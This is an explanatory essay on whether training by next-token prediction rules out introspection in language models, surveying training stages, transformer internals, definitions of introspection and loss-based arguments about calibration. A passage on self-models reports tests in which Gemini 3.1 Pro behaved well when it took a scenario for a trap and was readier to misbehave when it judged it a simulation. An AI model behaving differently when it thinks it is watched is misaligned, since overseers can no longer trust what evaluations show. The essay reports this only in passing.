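# Does Training on Next-Token Prediction Rule Out Introspection in Language Models?

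## What next-token prediction is and what counts as introspection

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it produced by people, and then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. These assistants readily describe how sure they are of an answer, how they composed a poem, or what they would choose in an imagined case. It is unclear how much of this talk draws on anything going on inside the model. One common argument holds that none of it does, because a system trained to predict human text has learned what people say about their minds and nothing about its own workings. However, a family of theories in neuroscience, known as predictive processing, treats the brain as a prediction machine too, and people do introspect, at least to some degree. Judging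 the argument requires knowing something about how models are trained and deciding what should count as introspection.

### Predicting the next token

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. For any stretch of text, the model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and divides the rest among the other tokens.

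Sebastian Raschka explains that a training step starts with a chunk of text. If the chunk is five tokens long, the first four tokens are the input and the last four are the correct answers, so the model makes four predictions. A mask keeps each position from using any later tokens. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the network) would affect the loss, and an optimizer changes all the weights slightly to lower it. The program then repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answers are already in the text.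 Since the whole text is available from the start, the model at this stage always predicts from the real preceding tokens rather than from its own earlier predictions.

To produce new text, the model processes the text so far, a program picks one token from the final distribution and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the most likely token. At a high temperature, it picks unlikely tokens more often and the prose becomes strange.

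### Inside the forward pass

The models in question are transformers, and one run of the network over its input is called a forward pass. The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks. A block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer takes the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the original token vector and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. An early layer's output remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token.

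Attention is the only step that connects one position with another. At each position, every attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) computes three further vectors, called the query, key and value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding (2026)* describes the query as the information a token needs, the key as the information it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all earlier positions and adds in the corresponding values, weighted by how well the keys match the query. The program caches old keys and values to avoid recomputing them.

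In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries the feature *Michael* to the position of "Jordan". The perceptron layers there combine the two names and retrieve what the weights store about Michael Jordan, including that he plays basketball. Another head then carries this information to the position of "plays", where the model uses it to predict the next word. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links to earlier positions behind the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B, each carrying 128 numbers.

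A language model carries information from one point in a conversation to the next through keys and values as well as the visible transcript. Even a word like "the" has keys and values that reflect what the model was computing at that point, and later positions can use them. However, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced, at its own position or earlier ones, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as an emitted token.

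A language model's "internal states" are its activations, the numbers the network computes for each input. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

### The stages of training, and which of them use the next-token loss

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. It produces a base model, which continues documents of any kind and does not yet behave like an assistant. *Olmo 3 (2025)*, the technical report on a family of open models, divides base-model training into pretraining proper, midtraining, and a stage that lets the model handle longer text. All three use the next-token loss, but on different text.

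Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the assistant's side of them. The loss is still the next-token loss, though Raschka notes that some recipes compute it only on the assistant's reply.

Later stages of training use different objectives. In preference training, the model gets pairs of answers to the same request, one accepted and one rejected, and the update makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious (2025)* uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", meaning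 scores that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. The models in *Alignment Pretraining (2026)*, which follows the Olmo 3 procedure but omits the reinforcement learning, were trained on 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150 thousand preference pairs.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the next-token loss, while preference training and reinforcement learning do not. The phrase "it only predicts the next token" can therefore refer to a model's output or to what its training rewarded. The first meaning fits every assistant, since the network produces a distribution over the next token even after reinforcement learning, but the second fits only base models and models trained no further than supervised fine-tuning.

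### Competing definitions of introspection

In ordinary use, introspection means knowing your own mind without observing yourself from outside. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without consulting any evidence, whereas other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. Philosophers call this asymmetry privileged access. Any self-report may be a confabulation, a plausible account that the speaker has invented without realizing it. Language models could easily confabulate, because their training text is full of human introspective reports that they can imitate.

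In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the most lenient definition of introspection proposed for language models. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state with the report. One of Google's Gemini models fails this test when it writes a short poem about elephants and then says that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and the report is best explained as imitation of human writers. Another Gemini model passes when it writes a sentence about elephants, judges whether the sentence is plain or wild, and infers from this whether its temperature setting is low or high. This report meets the causal condition because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected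 the model's conclusion.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. On this view, a correct report caused by the state it describes is not enough. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the reading when she wakes, she can correctly say that she has a fever, and the fever caused her to say so, but this is hardly introspection. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from its own text doesn't meet the definition either, since anyone can read the text. In the paper's tests, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. The definition needs some limit on the third party's computation because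 someone who holds a model's weights can in principle recompute every activation. Without a limit, no model would have privileged access to anything.

How demanding "privileged access" is thus depends on the observer. Aoki and colleagues choose one who sees only the input and output text. Privileged access then requires that this observer cannot reliably recover the quantity, while the model can access it because its internal states encode it. The choice of observer matters for a learned preference, because someone who sees a single conversation may have no way to tell what the model prefers, while someone who can make it choose a few hundred times can estimate the preference quite well.

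*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's correct report of a fact about itself as introspection if a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, does not report the fact correctly. For example, suppose a model correctly says, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication." If its training included a lot of negative feedback on its multiplications, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback, so the statement is probably not introspective. If there was no such feedback, it could be. The definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how introspection works. Binder and colleagues hypothesize that it works by self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then derives the requested property from it.

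Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, is more specific about the route from state to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
- *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may be repeating what training taught it to say without any inspection of its architecture.
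- *Internality.* The influence must not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that notices its last few replies were odd, and infers that someone has tampered with it, is reading a transcript. The temperature guess fails on the same ground.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register the fact about its state before or while it puts it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates whatever pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then simply yield to the push. The resulting sentence is true, grounded and internal, yet at no point before the last word did the model represent itself as thinking about love.

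Lindsey concedes that the last criterion is hard to demonstrate directly, and offers only indirect evidence for it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but far from sufficient, because everything a language model does is a computation over hidden states. A model judging whether a film review is favourable reads out an internal representation of sentiment, and nobody considers that introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable, and the right state would cause each report, but the rule would not monitor that state, just as a bimetallic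 strip bends with temperature without monitoring it. They compare introspection to reflective programs, which can obtain descriptions of the values in their own memory and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values.

This condition has no agreed test because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest signs to look for, such as whether the supposed self-monitoring signal generalises across different kinds of disturbance, and whether the model also uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Some researchers do not require this condition. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt Lindsey's criteria and count detecting an internally caused change as introspective access, provided the report is grounded, internal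 and not a direct translation of the change into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means and partly about mechanism, and better experiments could settle the part about mechanism.

Zakharova (2025) raises a broader philosophical objection in *Missing the Subject*. On functional accounts, a system introspects when it represents its own states and can use the result to guide behaviour. Zakharova argues that these accounts are too permissive because they cannot distinguish introspection from the self-regulation found throughout complex systems. Zakharova also argues that current models lack a persisting subject to whom the states could belong. Finally, a person who reports a pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is, while a model's self-reports, on Zakharova's account, rest on public text that would support the same judgement about some other system. This last point is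 the most open to challenge from evidence, since it would not explain a report that changes with the activations while the text stays the same. The other two points would survive such a finding, and someone who accepts them will read every positive result as showing only some kind of self-monitoring.

A workable middle definition of introspection is an accurate report of one's own internal state, caused by that state and not inferred from outside evidence. This is close to Lindsey's first three criteria and leaves the second-order condition as a separate question. The definition does not require the model to feel anything. Comșa and Shanahan distinguish the cognitive steps that lead to a self-report from the conscious experience that accompanies introspection in people, and their definition, like Lindsey's, covers only the cognitive steps.

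### Three links between a state and a report

A report is introspective in this sense when the model has an internal state and also carries an internal signal about that state, which other parts of the network can use. The words the model produces must depend on that signal.

In practice, these links do not always occur together. A model that classifies reviews has a state that tracks sentiment, but that doesn't mean anything in the model registers that the state is present. A signal can also exist without appearing in the model's answers. *Latent Introspection (2026)* describes cases where a model's intermediate layers show that it detected a change to its activations, but the signal is too weak to show in sampled answers. Zou and colleagues could suppress a model's report of where a change had occurred while other parts of the network still supplied the location. A model can also produce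 a report without either the state or the signal, as when Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud.

A model's self-reports can also lag behind its behavior. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model whose choices followed a set of preferences well before its descriptions of those preferences did. Their paper, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, likewise reserves the term "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and causally grounded. The next-token loss directly scores only the probabilities of words. It shapes the states and signals behind a self-report only insofar as they change those probabilities.

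## The argument that a text predictor has no use for introspection

Doubts about introspection in language models often begin with how developers train them. Written out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token of a text.
2. Other authors, nearly all of them people, wrote that text.
3. Information about its own activations does not help a model predict what someone else wrote.
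4. Training does not produce an ability that does nothing for the task.
5. Post-training rewards other things, but introspection is no help with those either.
6. The training text is full of people's reports about their own minds, and the model learns to write similar reports.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The strongest is the *impossibility claim*, that a system with this objective cannot introspect. The *presumption of absence* is weaker. It is the claim that a model could introspect, but we should assume it does not until someone shows otherwise, because nothing in training would lead it to. The *imitation claim*, which rests on premise 6, is that a model's self-reports are no evidence about its internal states, because it would produce the same reports with or without introspection. This could be true even of a model that does introspect.

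### From stochastic parrots to self-reports

The reasoning grew out of an older dispute about meaning. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how words combine but not about what they mean. "Stochastic parrot" became shorthand for the view that such a system understands nothing. In a 2023 paper quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly wrote that language models work on "fossilized" human language and cannot understand it because they lack "generative world models".

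By then there was some evidence against the point about world models. In late 2022, researchers reported that a small transformer trained only on the moves of Othello games had formed an internal representation of the board. The pseudonymous writer kromem recalls in *Simulating Simulators* (2026) that many people at the time still thought transformers mostly captured surface statistics.

But the doubt about introspection remains even if the parrot claim is false, because a model could represent Othello boards, French grammar and the moods of a character in a novel without representing anything about itself.

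### Why the objective does not make introspection impossible

The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that developers add fine-tuning and human feedback on top of next-token prediction. Some readers objected that these are only extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander replies that the objection confuses levels of optimization. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. The genes built a brain that learns from experience, mostly by predicting its sensory input if predictive processing is right, and this learning shaped the circuits people use to do sums. Someone doing sums is still thinking about numbers, not about reproduction or the next sensation. A monk can even use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. In the same way, an AI company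 picks a training objective, the objective shapes the weights, and the weights carry out whatever computation predicts well.

Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The line break is itself a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Anthropic found that Claude represents its position in the line along a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves, which nobody could have worked out from the training objective.

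This is a good reply to anyone who infers a model's mechanism from its training objective. It gives only limited support to introspection, because, as Alexander says in a footnote, nobody could have found the curves by asking Claude about them. People are just as unaware of the similarly strange geometry in the brain cells that track their location. Prediction can evidently produce complex mechanisms that the system cannot describe.

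Some people instead argue from the architecture that introspection is impossible. They say that transformers are feed-forward networks, so a model can never access what it was computing a moment ago. The pseudonymous researcher Janus has answered this by counting routes through the network, an argument vgel summarizes in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. Information can move up through the layers and across to later positions in any order, so Janus counts C(*m*+*n*, *n*) possible routes up *n* layers and across *m* positions. For ten layers and ten positions, that makes 184,756. The architecture therefore has many routes that could carry a signal about the model's own state, though the count doesn't show that any of them does.

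### Why knowing yourself might not help you predict others

In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, the philosopher Derek Shiller (2026) argues in detail for presuming that language models lack introspection. Shiller expects that developers could probably train models to introspect if they tried, but says that they have not tried and that it is hard to see how introspection would help a model in the training they actually use.

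Pretraining text comes mostly from people and occasionally from other language models, but never from the model in training. A person can predict other people partly by looking inward, because their minds work in similar ways. Someone who would find a remark embarrassing can guess that a friend would too. A language model's internal workings are probably quite unlike those of the people whose text it predicts, so looking inward would reveal little about them. On Shiller's account, a good model of people is much more useful to it than a good model of itself.

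Premise 3 is open to challenge, since a model might become good at imitating people by coming to resemble them. In a comment on the essay, one reader suggests that if a model's thought processes were close enough to human ones, accurate self-inspection could be the most direct way to imitate a person who introspects. Even a limited resemblance might be enough. People write "I think" and "if I remember rightly" more often about obscure facts, and a model is also less certain of obscure facts. A signal of its own uncertainty could therefore help it predict where a human writer will hedge. A direct estimate of how obscure the fact is could also help, though, and would involve no self-knowledge. Shiller calls the idea that models pick up introspection by becoming like us very speculative. Introspection might help a model predict dialogue, but it is less clear how it would help with code or scientific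 papers.

Premise 2 has become less true. Chatbot output has spread across the web, and developers use a lot of model-written text in post-training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a model's training data normally does not depend on anything the model does, but does once the data includes AI-generated text. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* predicts that models will learn more about themselves as the loop from their outputs back to their training data becomes faster or carries more information, though it labels the idea speculative. kromem suspects that later models may come to represent the hidden instructions, reasoning and safety filters behind the text of earlier ones, just as the Othello model came to represent a board it never saw. The evidence is anecdotal so far and includes Claude models that mentioned parts of a system prompt that did not exist.

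It is doubtful that any of this requires much introspection. If the author of a text is nearly a copy of the model, the model can predict the text by responding as it normally would, without representing its own states. The copy is also imperfect, since what a model learns from its predecessors' transcripts is knowledge about them, not about itself. Introspection would be more clearly useful if those transcripts contained accurate self-reports. If an earlier model tended to say it was unsure when it really was, a later model that is unsure about the same questions could use its own uncertainty to predict those words. If the earlier model was only imitating people, introspection would not help the later model make that prediction.

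### Whether post-training changes the incentives

Shiller also considers the later stages of training. Training on human preferences rewards knowledge of which answers people like. A model that can gauge its own certainty might make up fewer facts, but Shiller, citing the philosopher Peter Carruthers, holds that this doesn't require introspection. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers looks more likely to favor introspection, because a model that can detect that its approach is failing can try another. Shiller replies that it can detect this by rereading what it has written, just as it can spot a mistake in a user's text. Introspection might help a model learn general lessons about its own reasoning over many problems, but Shiller thinks this is no use to a system that trains on each problem separately and has no lasting memory.

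That last reply overlooks the fact that the model's weights change after each batch. The model does not remember earlier problems, but these changes are how it acquires every other general skill. The premise that other authors wrote the text also fails in reinforcement learning, where the model produces the text that the training program scores. Whether the model should do a multiplication in one step or write out the working depends on how good it is at multiplication, so a signal about its own reliability would be useful. Rereading the transcript would not supply this signal, because the model has to choose before there is anything to reread.

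Shiller is also cautious because reinforcement learning strengthens things a model can already do moderately well, and it is not obvious that it could create a robust new capacity from nothing. If that is right, post-training could turn a rudimentary signal into something useful, but only if the base model already had that signal.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) offers a different reason to expect self-models after post-training. An assistant that has to please people needs some idea of what they expect, including what they expect of the assistant. The essay compares this to a chess player who has left a piece undefended and sees the opponent overlook it. The player moves quickly and feigns indifference, because a long pause might reveal the mistake. This requires the player to have a picture of how they look to the opponent. As a possible example in a language model, the essay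 cites Google DeepMind tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a scenario was artificial. The model tended to avoid bad behavior when it took the scenario for a trap, and was readier to misbehave when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation.

Gemini's behavior here suggests that it keeps track of what the tester wants from it. But a model could learn how others see it entirely from what people write about AI assistants, without using any signal from its own activations. This argument therefore supports a self-model more than it supports introspection.

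### Why one useful kind of self-monitoring might not spread

Shiller argues that even if training rewards some self-monitoring, it need not give a model a general ability to monitor itself. An early animal that benefited from telling day from night would have evolved some sensitivity to light, but we would have no reason to expect it to see color or recognize objects. Human introspection is fairly systematic, at least for conscious states. One explanation is that whatever enters a shared workspace in the brain becomes both conscious and available for report. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why a language model's self-monitoring would be systematic.

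Shiller imagines training a model on an artificial self-monitoring task. The experimenters occasionally copy the residual stream from one token position to the next, and the model has to count how often this happened. A model would probably find this very hard at first and become good at it with training. But there is no clear reason why this training should make it better at reporting its confidence or its plans, because its attention heads would have learned to fetch the information needed to count duplicates, and reporting confidence or plans requires different information.

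It is still conceivable that one mechanism could cover many states, without a separate one for each kind of thought. Lindsey has speculated that models contain an anomaly detector, which responds when activations are unexpected given the context. Shiller thinks such a detector could well be useful, since odd combinations of concepts may deserve a closer look. However, detecting an anomaly is several steps short of having a representation of it that the model can reason about. It is also unclear why the model would represent the anomaly as a fact about itself, since it could just as well be part of the model's picture of whoever is writing the text.

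Shiller's point limits what any single positive result can show. If a model reports its uncertainty accurately, that is at best weak evidence that what it says about its moods is also accurate.

### What "I" refers to

Finally, Shiller argues that even if a model did introspect, it would have learned to keep the results out of its predictions. For example, a model might be predicting a Reddit thread in which one user says they have no mental imagery and asks another what they see when they look inward. The second user's reply breaks off after "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Anything the model could detect in its own activations is irrelevant to the next word, because "I" refers to the Reddit user. Nearly every "I" in the pretraining text likewise refers to someone other than the model.

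Shiller sees no reason why a chat with an assistant should be different. As input to the network, it is much like another thread with two participants, and nothing requires the model to identify with one of them. Shiller therefore suggests imagining that every apparently introspective result appeared in a Reddit comment instead of an assistant's answer. Most people would then suspect an odd mechanism or a quirk before introspection.

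An assistant's self-descriptions could be accurate even if the model does not introspect. Suppose a base model writes a scene in which Spider-Man makes a difficult choice, and then an interview in which he describes his values. The two will probably fit together, because the model draws on the same knowledge of the character for both. Shiller thinks an assistant's self-descriptions may work the same way. If fine-tuning makes the assistant's choices riskier, it may do this by changing an internal description of the assistant to something like "likes risks". The assistant would then also call itself a risk-taker, without any introspection by the model.

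The problem of "I" is serious for base models, and it gives a good reason why a signal could exist inside one without showing up in its text. It is less serious for assistants trained with reinforcement learning. During that training, the model generates the assistant's side of the conversation, and a statement such as "I can do this in my head" can lead to a good or bad score depending on what the model can actually do. A Reddit user's "I" has no such connection to the model's abilities. The working definition of introspection also doesn't require the model to have a view about who "I" is.

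### Training in acting

A base model learns to predict human self-reports, among other text, and the same commenter on Shiller's essay calls this "training in acting". An actor can play a man in pain without being in pain. The comparison also suggests that describing itself accurately can make a base model's predictions worse. People who have added two large numbers often write that they carried the one, so a base model asked how it did a sum should write that too, whatever method it used. The commenter expects a base model's self-descriptions to hide any differences between its workings and a person's.

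Self-reports are the main way to find out whether a person is in pain. Perez and Long (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that, under the right circumstances, self-reports could also help show whether an AI system has morally significant states. If the imitation claim is correct, ordinary conversation does not provide those circumstances.

An assistant that says it has no access to its internal states may also be reciting what it learned in training. The training text contains plenty of skeptical writing about AI, and developers can use human feedback to teach a model to deny having an inner life. vgel suggests that both leave circuits that suppress any claim to introspect, whatever the model detects.

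A model's report of an internal state is evidence for that state to the extent that the report is more likely when the state is present than when it is absent. If a model would say "I feel uneasy" equally often in both cases, the statement is not evidence of unease. This is probably true of most of what chatbots say about their feelings. But the two probabilities can differ, and researchers can check whether they do by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. If the report changed as a result, imitation would not fully explain it, although the new activations might simply make the model more inclined to talk about a certain subject.

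### From "not selected for" to "absent"

Premise 4 is the weakest step in the argument, because selection often produces by-products. Evolution did not select people for reading or chess, but both abilities came from others that it did select for. Shiller finds it mysterious that people evolved introspection, since bad introspection does not seem very useful and good introspection could hardly have appeared in a single generation, and suggests that it too may be partly a by-product of other traits. The commenter disagrees and imagines a youngster who asks an elder why he struck the flint higher up this time, and who would learn more from even a vague answer than from none. If Shiller is right about people, though, a system can come to introspect without much selection for it, and the same could happen in a language model.

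So the presumption of absence does not follow logically. It can still be a reasonable starting point, because abilities that training rewards are more common than abilities that appear by accident, especially complicated ones. How much the starting point matters depends on later evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has some introspective ability, then sees a test result that is ten times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 34%. Someone who began at 30% would end up at about 81%. Two people can therefore accept the same experiment and draw different conclusions from it because they disagree about how much use a text predictor has for introspection.

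The starting probability should also depend on which ability is being considered. A low probability is reasonable for describing moods, because no common stage of training checks whether a model does this correctly. The probability should be higher for judging confidence, because a model that misjudges what it knows will give wrong answers, which reinforcement learning can penalize.

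## What the training loss fixes and what it leaves open

The next-token loss is a formula, so part of the disagreement about what it can produce has a mathematical answer. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability that token *x* comes next in a given context, and *q*(*x*) for the probability the model assigns to it. The expected loss in that context, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

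where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training averages this quantity over the contexts that occur in the text. A little algebra splits it into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose that "a" follows some context 90% of the time and "b" follows it 10% of the time. The entropy is then 0.47 bits. A model that gives each letter 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so its divergence is 0.53 bits. Training can lower the loss to 0.47 bits by eliminating the divergence, but no further.

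The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A model at the minimum therefore gives the true probabilities in every context that occurs in the data, whatever algorithm it uses to compute them.

### Equal losses, different networks

A context that never occurs has no weight in the average loss, so the loss does not constrain the model's behavior there. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated this in *Position* (2024) with small transformers trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string begins with "abaa", but a model given that prompt can still obey half of the rule by finishing with equal numbers of a's and b's. Normally trained models did this 43.7% of the time. The researchers trained two more sets of models with an extra loss term that pushed one set towards equal numbers and the other away from them. All the models reached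 the same minimal test loss, but they produced equal numbers at very different rates.

Almost any context could occur in real text, but very rare ones have almost no weight in the training loss. Reizinger and colleagues also studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They proved that, for a certain kind of training data, some distributions are arbitrarily close to the true one in KL divergence but lack this ability. People almost never write questions about a model's activations, so the same reasoning applies to them. It also applies to concept injection, in which an experimenter puts the activations into states that ordinary text might never produce.

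Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ internally. We could add to any network a circuit that detects some feature of the network's activations and writes the result into a direction that no later layer reads. The outputs and the loss would stay the same, but only the enlarged network would carry this signal about its own state. A low loss therefore cannot show whether a network monitors itself, so it is more useful to ask when monitoring would lower the loss.

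### Tracking a hidden author

Suppose that two authors each wrote half the texts in a training set. The first writes "a" with probability 0.9 at each step and "b" otherwise. The second writes "a" with probability 0.1. The model receives the letters but not the authors' names.

After "aa", the first author has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second has 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the first author is writing is 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.988. The probability that the next letter is "a" is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.890. After "ab", the authors are equally likely again, and the probability that the next letter is "a" falls to 0.5.

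A network that minimizes the loss has to match these numbers. If *w* is the probability that the first author is writing, the correct prediction for "a" is 0.1 + 0.8*w*, so the prediction determines *w*. The network therefore has to estimate who is writing, even though no label in the data mentions an author. Researchers have found such estimates in the activations of small trained networks.

However, the hidden cause here is the author, not the network. A statistician could calculate the same 0.890 by hand without knowing anything about the network.

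### Predicting with an unreliable memory

In a different example, the network can lower its loss by monitoring itself. Suppose a text contains a factual question whose answer is one of two words, both equally likely in advance. The writer knows the answer, but the network has to recall it from its weights. Its recall works 70% of the time and otherwise returns one of the two words at random.

The recalled word is correct with probability 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, since half of the random words are right. If the network cannot detect whether recall worked, it minimizes its expected loss by giving the recalled word 85% every time. That loss is −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15, or 0.61 bits. If it can detect whether recall worked, it gives the recalled word nearly 100% when recall worked, at almost no loss, and splits its probability evenly when recall failed, at a loss of 1 bit. The average loss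 is then 0.30 bits.

The loss therefore rewards a signal about the network's own reliability, even though someone else wrote the text. This contradicts the premise that information about its own activations cannot help a model predict another author's text. It holds even if the writer's mind is unlike the network and the writer expresses no doubt. However, the loss rewards any cue that separates good recall from bad, and the obscurity of the question might be as useful as a signal about the network itself.

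Real models show something similar. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of its most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

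To make such an adjustment from the first word onwards, the network needs its confidence to be available before it writes anything. The researchers conjecture that models learn these adjustments during pretraining whenever they are easy to learn, so base models should be calibrated wherever they can easily predict their own answers. In more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion weights. The theory's prediction does not cover models trained with other losses, such as DPO.

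They also tested the conjecture more directly on base models of five sizes. They trained a small set of extra weights to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a math question alone. Where these predictions were more accurate, the underlying model also tended to be better calibrated. The result fits the theory, but the extra weights were trained to make the prediction, so the original network may have contained only the information needed to form a confidence estimate, not the estimate itself.

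### Whether sensing uncertainty requires a second-order representation

Shiller, following Carruthers, replied that a system can gauge its certainty without introspecting. The argument comes from a debate about animals, which Carruthers and Williams (2019) take up in *Comparative Metacognition*. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges which of two lines is longer. It earns a reward for a correct choice and has to wait briefly after a wrong one, but it can also skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the judgment gets harder, and some researchers conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

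Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys are only assessing risk. Faced with two similar lines, a monkey sees neither choice as likely to succeed, dislikes both, and skips the trial. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought, whereas "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a higher-order one, because it is about another mental state. One process can control another, as attention controls perception, or respond to its output, without being about it. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers applies the same explanation to memory tests that an animal may decline. The animal can follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplies X. It declines if no image comes up, and never has to think about its memory.

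A network could solve the recall problem in an equally simple way. Suppose recall adds a number *s* to the score of one word. When recall works, *s* is about 10, and softmax gives that word a probability of 0.99995. When recall fails, *s* is close to 0, and softmax gives each word about 50%. The expected loss is 0.30 bits, the best possible, even though nothing in the network represents whether recall succeeded.

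Another network might recall a word with equal strength in both cases and use a separate circuit to detect failures and cancel the score. It would give the same outputs and so have the same loss. This circuit does track recall, though Carruthers and Williams might still deny that its signal is *about* recall. As Singh and colleagues suggested, it would help to check whether the network also uses the signal for other purposes.

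Carruthers's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the loss requires second-order representation. It does not support the premise about other authors, because information about recall improves the prediction in both networks. It also leaves open whether the strength of recall could cause an accurate report. If a model output "I'm not sure" because *s* was small, the report would meet the working definition of introspection, with or without a second-order representation. Proust (2019) suggests that people read "metacognition" as a representation of a representation partly because of the Greek prefix.

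But nothing in the recall example trains the model to make such a report. The network's uncertainty takes the form of probability spread over two words. In pretraining text, "I'm not sure" expresses the author's doubts, not the network's. People can also act on their uncertainty without being good at reporting it. Carruthers and Williams describe a study by Nicholson and colleagues that gave adults with and without autism a skipping task like the monkeys' and also asked them to state their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping, but their confidence judgments were worse. Carruthers and Williams concede that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

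### How later tokens train earlier activations

A signal about the network's state might lower the loss even if it doesn't help predict the next token, because it can help predict later ones. Through attention, the prediction at each position depends on activations at earlier positions, and backpropagation follows the same paths in reverse. The loss at token 50 can therefore change how the network processes token 5. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions *i* and *j*, with *j* at or after *i*. Each term measures how the computation at *i* affects the loss at *j*. The terms in which *j* is later than *i* reward the network for preparing information in advance, which Wu et al. call pre-caching.

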